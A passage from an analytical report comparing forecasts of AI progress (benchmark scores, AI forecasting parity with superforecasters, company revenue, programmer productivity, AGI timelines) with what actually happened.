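Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that many experts expected progress to slow down. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median date for eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2037 among the public, and 2028, closer to the trend, among superforecasters. These are medians of separate questions, so any individual expert may not have given both answers.

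#### Research mathematics

The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%.

The panel's question covers only Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark's four difficulty tiers, so even a near-perfect score on Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems, would not officially settle it. But a system that solved nearly all of Tier 4 would almost certainly score above 75% on the easier tiers.

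#### Disagreement behind the median

Many individual forecasters may be right even when the median forecast is wrong. Murphy and colleagues asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians have solved one of these seven famous problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

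The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, so GPT-5.2's result would have surprised them much less. The institute plans to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they think about other topics.

Superforecasters have also changed their views more than experts have. The panel rates AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters still expected a slightly smaller effect than experts did, but they gave an earlier date for eight-hour tasks and a slightly earlier median date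 for AGI.

### When would AI match superforecasters?

AI might itself learn to forecast well, and the institute measures progress towards this with a benchmark called ForecastBench. In each round, AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no questions about future events. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

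In October 2025, the best AI model trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 Brier points. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI scores were improving by about 0.016 points a year and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, gave November 2026.

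Other predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters varied widely. On a podcast that the Forecasting Research Institute cited when announcing its October results, Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. LEAP panelists forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Their median dates, which the institute published in February 2026, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

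The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up. If that counts as reaching the milestone, the forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecaster | Published | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver | 2025 | In 10–15 years | At least nine years early |
| Tyler Cowen | 2025 | In 1–2 years | About on time |
| The institute's trend line | October 2025 | Late 2026 | A few months early |
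| LEAP superforecasters | February 2026 | 2028 | About two years early |
| LEAP experts | February 2026 | 2030 | About four years early |
| LEAP public | February 2026 | 2033 | About seven years early |

The last three verdicts are the least certain because the panel's question was about beating the superforecasters, not matching them. The simple trend line came closest of the forecasts with a specific date.

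### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, was about a leaderboard that allows developers to add tools and combine several models. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh their reasoning and give a final probability.

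The institute could not statistically distinguish Cassi's overall accuracy from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value does not prove equal accuracy, because a test with few results can miss a real difference. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

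In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the claim. Some of its objections predated the result. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it had quoted LEAP panelists who expected AI to beat the benchmark fairly soon, partly because of how the benchmark works, and who doubted that this would mean much.

#### A human score from 2024

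The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' score comes from a single round of forecasts, made by 39 of them on 21 July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then and have steadily improved. Good Judgment adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have found that teams are more accurate than individuals.

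To compare people and AI systems on different questions, the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. If the market gives an event a 70% chance and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

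The leaderboard converts this into a Brier Index by the formula

100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the market's average squared error over all resolved market questions. In August 2026, C was about 0.0769, which gives the superforecasters 75.6. In April they had 80.3. Their forecasts had not changed, but the newer questions were harder for the market, and C had risen by 37%. It would therefore be wrong to compare the superforecasters' index from April with an AI system's index from August.

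A commenter under the October announcement noted that the comparison is between a single language model and the median of a crowd of superforecasters. This favours the humans, because taking the median considerably improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament. It matters less for Cassi, which also combines several forecasts.

#### Questions that reward looking things up

Half of ForecastBench's questions are about standard data series, and AI systems can search large amounts of data much faster than people. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about unusual events.

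Good Judgment replied that many market questions are also about data, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its clients more often ask about new political situations for which there is little data. Good Judgment had also pointed out in April that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, whereas most of its own clients need probabilities for several possible outcomes or a range of numbers.

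#### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. An earlier study by the institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given. Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were also repeating market prices.

Dominus's analysis partly answers this. A forecaster who submitted the displayed market price would have had a Brier Index of about 70.9 in August 2026. The institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market, and copying the price exactly would have raised their scores. But Cassi scored 76.6, almost six points above the copying level, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, were almost five points above it. Copying the displayed price alone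 therefore can't explain Cassi's result, though Cassi might have looked up a more recent price, which would have added about one point.

Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. This supports the objection, but only for one system on one narrow type of question.

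#### Many attempts

With enough entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck, as a LEAP panelist warned. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 were clearly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none was clearly better.

Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Without the correction, both beat the market by more than chance would usually produce. Dominus considers this lenient test fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose score was the baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled it out after it had topped the leaderboard, and the analysis largely reused the results that had put it there.

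The institute does not seem to have replied to Good Judgment directly. In its July announcement, it had already acknowledged that the human score was old and that the confidence intervals overlapped, and had described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also promised a new round of superforecasts and updated dataset questions for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a continuous competition in which forecasters can update their answers, because the score from another single round would also soon be out of date.

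### Metaculus's comparison on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a comparison that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, answer the same questions as AI systems, or bots, during the same season. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, which the professionals don't answer, so a bot picked because of luck has no advantage in the comparison. It then combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. The questions include yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical ones.

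The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last row comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the other rows come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
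| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 | No |

Bots showed no clear improvement through the first four seasons, then almost closed the gap within a year. Other evidence from mid-2025 also shows AI trailing expert forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had lower (better) Brier scores than the site's general crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals had won every season by a large margin. That statement fits the results from the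 first half of 2025, but not those from either season of 2026.

The professionals kept a lead in the summer of 2026, but it was far too small to show that they were better. Individually, four of the ten still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins on the rest. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 summer entrants lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

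In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. That forecast remains open, because a near-tie does not count as surpassing them. AI has won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a looser contest that is open to anyone. AI systems finished first, second and fifth on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with one of the companies that enters these contests, called such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. He nevertheless thinks AI is now close to human performance, which he did not think a year earlier.

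The Metaculus results make the institute's claim of parity more believable because they come from a different set of professionals and do not depend on a human score from 2024. In 2026, AI probably caught up with very good human forecasters on short-term questions. It is still unknown whether AI could match a team of superforecasters who discuss and update their forecasts.

Equal accuracy on these questions may not carry over to harder types of forecast. One harder type is the conditional forecast, which estimates how likely one event is if another happens first. The institute found in about 2025 that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions. Researchers interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in late 2026 thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional forecasts, and were preparing an experiment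 to measure the gap.

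## Registered forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and productivity

Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of figures that anyone can look up on a set date, such as the best AI score on a benchmark or the revenue of AI companies. These figures leave less room for dispute than most milestones in the researcher surveys. Organisers have also collected such forecasts several times, so we can check whether forecasters kept underestimating AI.

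### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. He recruited the forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, which averaged about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants.

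*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were also in the 2022 tournament.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2 points too low |
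| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 4 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. AI almost reached the 2025 figure three years early. Steinhardt had found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high when he first saw it.

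The MATH error was so large partly because of timing. Google announced its Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the forecasts fell due. If the announcement had come a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been a few points too high, but the forecast for 2023 would still have been far too low.

Two other forecasts suggest that neither low effort nor Hypermind's software explains the whole error. The pay was low, so these forecasters may not have tried very hard, and the software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his own predictions, thought the MATH result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The group had no such limit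 and gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even by then.

A commenter under Steinhardt's review suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. Few people had tried to do well on MATH in 2021, so forecasters had good reason to give a wide range. The commenter admitted that this was easier to see in hindsight.

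### Researchers and professional forecasters in 2023

Steinhardt suspected in 2022 that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He could not check, because researchers had not registered any forecasts, so he published his own for June 2023 and encouraged others to do the same.

By that date, the best MATH score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 with extra training in mathematics, and GPT-4 itself had scored 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither should have surprised him much. His published reasoning also held up fairly well. He had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that developers would train newer models on more data.

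The Metaculus community was slightly more optimistic about progress than Steinhardt and did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again underestimated MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, about 14 points below the eventual score. Steinhardt publicly called it too low at the time, because he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

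He also wanted to compare the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but they had forecast scores for 2024, not 2023. So he used Metaculus's newer forecasts for 2024 as a stand-in for the outcome. The table shows the probability Metaculus forecasters gave in August 2023 that the score would exceed each group's 95th percentile. Each group had given this a 5% chance.

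| Benchmark | Above the superforecasters' 95th percentile | Above the AI experts' 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

This test is indirect, because the Metaculus forecasts could also have been wrong. But the tournament's results later confirmed that the experts had been closer than the superforecasters on both benchmarks.

The experts may have done better than the superforecasters partly because they knew the latest news. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage. The experts' first forecasts were already higher, and Steinhardt thinks they may have already heard about Minerva.

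Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters. The ranking covered only two questions and included his own forecasts, but it raised his opinion of researchers as forecasters. He had based his earlier low opinion on casual conversations, and he concluded that experts forecast better when they write down numbers and have some reward for accuracy. He added that experts who choose to register forecasts may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

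### Metaculus on AI and on everything else

Metaculus did well on Steinhardt's two benchmarks, but its wider record on AI is weaker than its record on other subjects. Alexander reports an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of which were about AI. Grilo compared Metaculus's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has happened in *s* of *n* past cases a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2) of happening in the next one. An event that happened in two of the last eight years would get a 30% probability for the next year.

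Metaculus beat this rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on AI questions. The improvement on AI questions was about 70% as large, not about half as large, as Alexander describes it. The figures date from 2023 and don't show whether Metaculus forecasts of AI progress were too fast or too slow. The improvement may be smaller because AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, because Metaculus asked harder questions about AI, or because its users know less about it.

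According to another commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 review, the Minerva result moved Metaculus's forecast of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from about ten years away to about seven, or roughly 2029. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, about four years earlier than forecast, though the Metaculus question may set stricter conditions.

### Predictions for the end of 2025

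Late in 2024, the website AI Digest began asking its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people took part. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, which made the group much more optimistic about AI progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

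The survey opened shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best scores on two of the benchmarks. The table gives those scores before and after the announcement.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
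| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

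#### Benchmarks

The median forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the SWE-bench problems on which models often failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These tests may have kept scores below the forecasts.

The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, because such scores would attract scrutiny. Others argued that the tasks were hard but did not extend the trend in past scores. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but later raised the actual score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which makes the error about 13 points. OSWorld's makers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its scores are hard to compare over time.

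The near-perfect combined forecast for FrontierMath overstates how accurate the forecasters were, because two opposite errors partly cancelled out. The median forecast among people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. The Hypermind forecasters had also underestimated progress before Minerva.

For each question, more than 100 respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is reasonably good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did.

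Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 were slightly less accurate at forecasting benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people disagree about what benchmark scores imply for AGI. A person can expect rapid improvement on a test and still think AGI is decades away, because the test leaves out much of what people do at work.

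#### Risk ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, roughly the same as answering 50% each time.

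The forecast for weapons was the worst of the three. Many respondents argued, probably correctly, that AI would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, but OpenAI's higher rating also applied to a model that could give enough help to people with only basic training.

#### Revenue and public attention

Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. A few may have confused annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) with total revenue for 2025, which was lower. But the survey supplied a starting figure, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have avoided this mistake.

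The starting figure of $4.7 billion caused a larger error, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

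Respondents made the opposite error about public attention, overestimating by more than a factor of three how many people would name technology as the country's main problem. Some expected job losses and safety concerns to cause a sharp rise. Others seem to have picked a small round number.

#### Cotra's review of her own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, finished third in the survey. She registered her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. A year later, she found that she had expected too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, but far too little revenue: she had predicted $17 billion, and by her figures the result was about $30.5 billion. Cotra noted that this was the reverse of the common view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

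She had misread the question as asking about total revenue for the year, but this didn't affect her answer because she had reached it by multiplying the survey's starting figure.

Cotra predicted combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for December 2026, with a one in five chance of more than $300 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's reached $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. Together, these figures come to more than $67 billion, not counting Anthropic's growth after March, so her forecast could easily be too low again.

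#### How the most bullish forecasters did

Some staff of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also took the survey. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer finished 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well on Cybench, where most people's forecasts were too low, and on public attention, where most were too high. Their worst errors came from expecting too much progress on SWE-bench and RE-Bench. These ranks cover only staff who agreed to be named. Their colleague Lifland, who kept his own entry anonymous, chose the scoring method and judged the outcomes.

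### AI 2027 against events

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 contained many figures that we can now check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimated that measurable progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, developments that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality.

The average conceals large differences:

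- **Software problems.** The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth that much by June.
- **Length of coding tasks.** METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast trajectory from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

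The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. If each prediction counts equally, the average rises to 75% and the median to 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because they considered computing power less informative about AI's abilities.

The scenario's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was well behind pace, largely because its starting figure was too high. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for the start of that year. AI had become more useful over the year, but from a lower level than the project had assumed.

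In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70% and 90%. It also changed its method, so the higher grade does not necessarily mean that progress sped up. It dropped older predictions, including the one for SWE-bench in mid-2025, which had been among the furthest behind. Its largest error was now in its forecast of public attention to AI, which had barely changed in the survey it used. The scenario also described China's government bringing the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, and the project judged that this had not happened.

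The authors graded their own work, although they published their figures, and the scenario had always run ahead of their median forecast.

### Forecasts of how much AI helps programmers

A METR trial tested a different kind of forecast, about how useful existing AI tools were. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers chose 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The most common tools were the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

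Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, outside economists predicted a 39% reduction and outside machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The trial was small and covered experienced programmers working on familiar code, who may have had less to gain from AI than most. Still, the participants' beliefs about tools they were using themselves differed more from the measured results than any of the benchmark forecasts for 2025 did.

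#### METR's later measurements

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

Neither result clearly shows an effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, especially since METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

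Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a programmer's tasks from 20 hours to 2 and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will find no benefit.

In May, METR (2026) reported a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI encourages people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an elaborate chart of their data.

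METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. On one measure, the median respondent estimated a twofold gain in value for March 2026 and forecast a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027.

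### Who underestimated what

Benchmark scores were underestimated most in 2021 and 2022, mainly by professional forecasters and generalists. The Hypermind forecasters underestimated MMLU scores two years in a row. Steinhardt and Metaculus were about right for 2023, and the AI Digest respondents erred in both directions for 2025.

| Forecast made | By whom | What they forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
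| 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | MATH and MMLU in 2022 | Far too low |
| 2022 | Hypermind forecasters | MMLU in 2023 | Too low |
| 2022 | Steinhardt and Metaculus | MATH and MMLU in 2023 | About right |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | Five benchmarks in 2025 | Two about right, two too low, one too high |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | AI companies' revenue | Almost half too low |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | Public attention | More than three times too high |
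| 2025 | AI 2027 authors | OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | Slightly too low |
| 2025 | AI 2027 authors | SWE-bench in mid-2025 | Too high |
| 2025 | Programmers and experts | Time saved by AI tools | Too high |

The accuracy of these forecasts seems to have depended at least as much on who made them as on when they were made. The AI Digest respondents were mostly people who followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, unlike the professionals Steinhardt had recruited four years earlier, so their results don't show that forecasters in general had learned from their errors by 2025. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were still too cautious about hard programming problems late that year.

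Customers paid AI companies much more than even enthusiasts expected, which is surprising if AI saved programmers as little time as METR's experiments suggest. Part of the explanation is that the first trial used tools from early 2025, while much of the revenue growth came later. People may also value AI for reasons other than speed, or believe that it helps them more than it does. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month, although METR considers this weak evidence. Revenue measures how much people will pay for AI, so forecasters who underestimated it did not necessarily underestimate how much work AI can do.

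## How forecasts of AGI itself have moved

Several groups have forecast AGI more than once, so we can check how their dates changed, though we can't yet score these forecasts as we can those of benchmark results or revenue. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It also found none of the forecasts especially reliable.

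The table gives the main series. Each entry in the last column starts with the year in which people made the forecast.

| Forecaster | What must happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2016: 2061<br>2022: 2059<br>2023: 2047<br>December 2024: 2042 |
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2016: 2138<br>2022: 2164<br>2023: 2116<br>December 2024: 2098 |
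| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes the SAT (a US college entrance exam), interprets ambiguous sentences, plays video games and passes a Turing test | Early 2020: 2055<br>After GPT-3: 2033<br>August 2025: April 2027<br>July 2026: August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system answers expert questions on any subject, passes programming interviews, assembles a LEGO set and passes a Turing test | 2020: about 2040<br>2022: about 2030 |
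| Ajeya Cotra | AI can do everything as well as people | 2020: 2052<br>2022: 2040 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | None given; 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | The same | None given; 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 |
| 2026 panel, experts | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
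| 2026 panel, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The early Metaculus dates and both of Cotra's come from Alexander, who gives only rough ranges for the stronger question. The 2022 date for all occupations comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

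Different rows are hard to compare because their definitions differ and even small changes in wording can move a survey date by decades. Changes within a row are more informative. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but most of the respondents were different people, and in 2023 AI Impacts drew them from six publication venues instead of two.

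A small recent poll gives much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than HLMI. More than half the respondents also thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held this view while also saying that AGI existed or was at most five years away. With so few respondents, the poll is weak evidence that researchers' views have changed since December 2024.

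### Converting the 2026 panel's dates

The 2026 panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than its overall forecast would be. On that assumption, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Multiplying the forecasts by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

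The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. That is roughly double the 20.5% chance by 2050 that superforecasters gave in 2022. The experts' figure for 2050 fell slightly over the same period, from 46% to 40%.

The participants and definitions changed, which could explain much of this, and the 2022 expert figure rests on only five answers. Hadshar explains that nobody could check forecasts for years after 2030 in time to pay prizes, so the 2022 organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best tended to be more sceptical of fast progress, but there is little evidence on whether they are also better at forecasting the distant future.

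### Platt's law

Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, holds that people always forecast human-level AI about 30 years ahead. Alexander explains that 30 years is attractive because it is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that nobody asks which current research will get us there. The forecaster will also probably have retired by then. If the law were exactly true, forecast dates would move one year later every year.

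Alexander tested this idea on the 32 narrower milestones in the AI Impacts surveys. If researchers had held to fixed dates, their forecasts would not have changed between 2016 and 2022. If they had always said a milestone was the same number of years away, the dates would have moved six years later. The median change was three years later, halfway between the two. The average change was about one year later, because three of the dates moved much earlier. Seven of the 32 dates moved at least six years later.

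The AGI dates fit the law less well. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in the 2016 forecast, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. If researchers had kept saying 45 years, the 2024 forecast would have been 2069 instead of 2042. The law does describe some forecasts from around 2020, when Cotra's date was 32 years away and Metaculus's weaker question had opened at 35, but Cotra's date has since moved to 18 years away.

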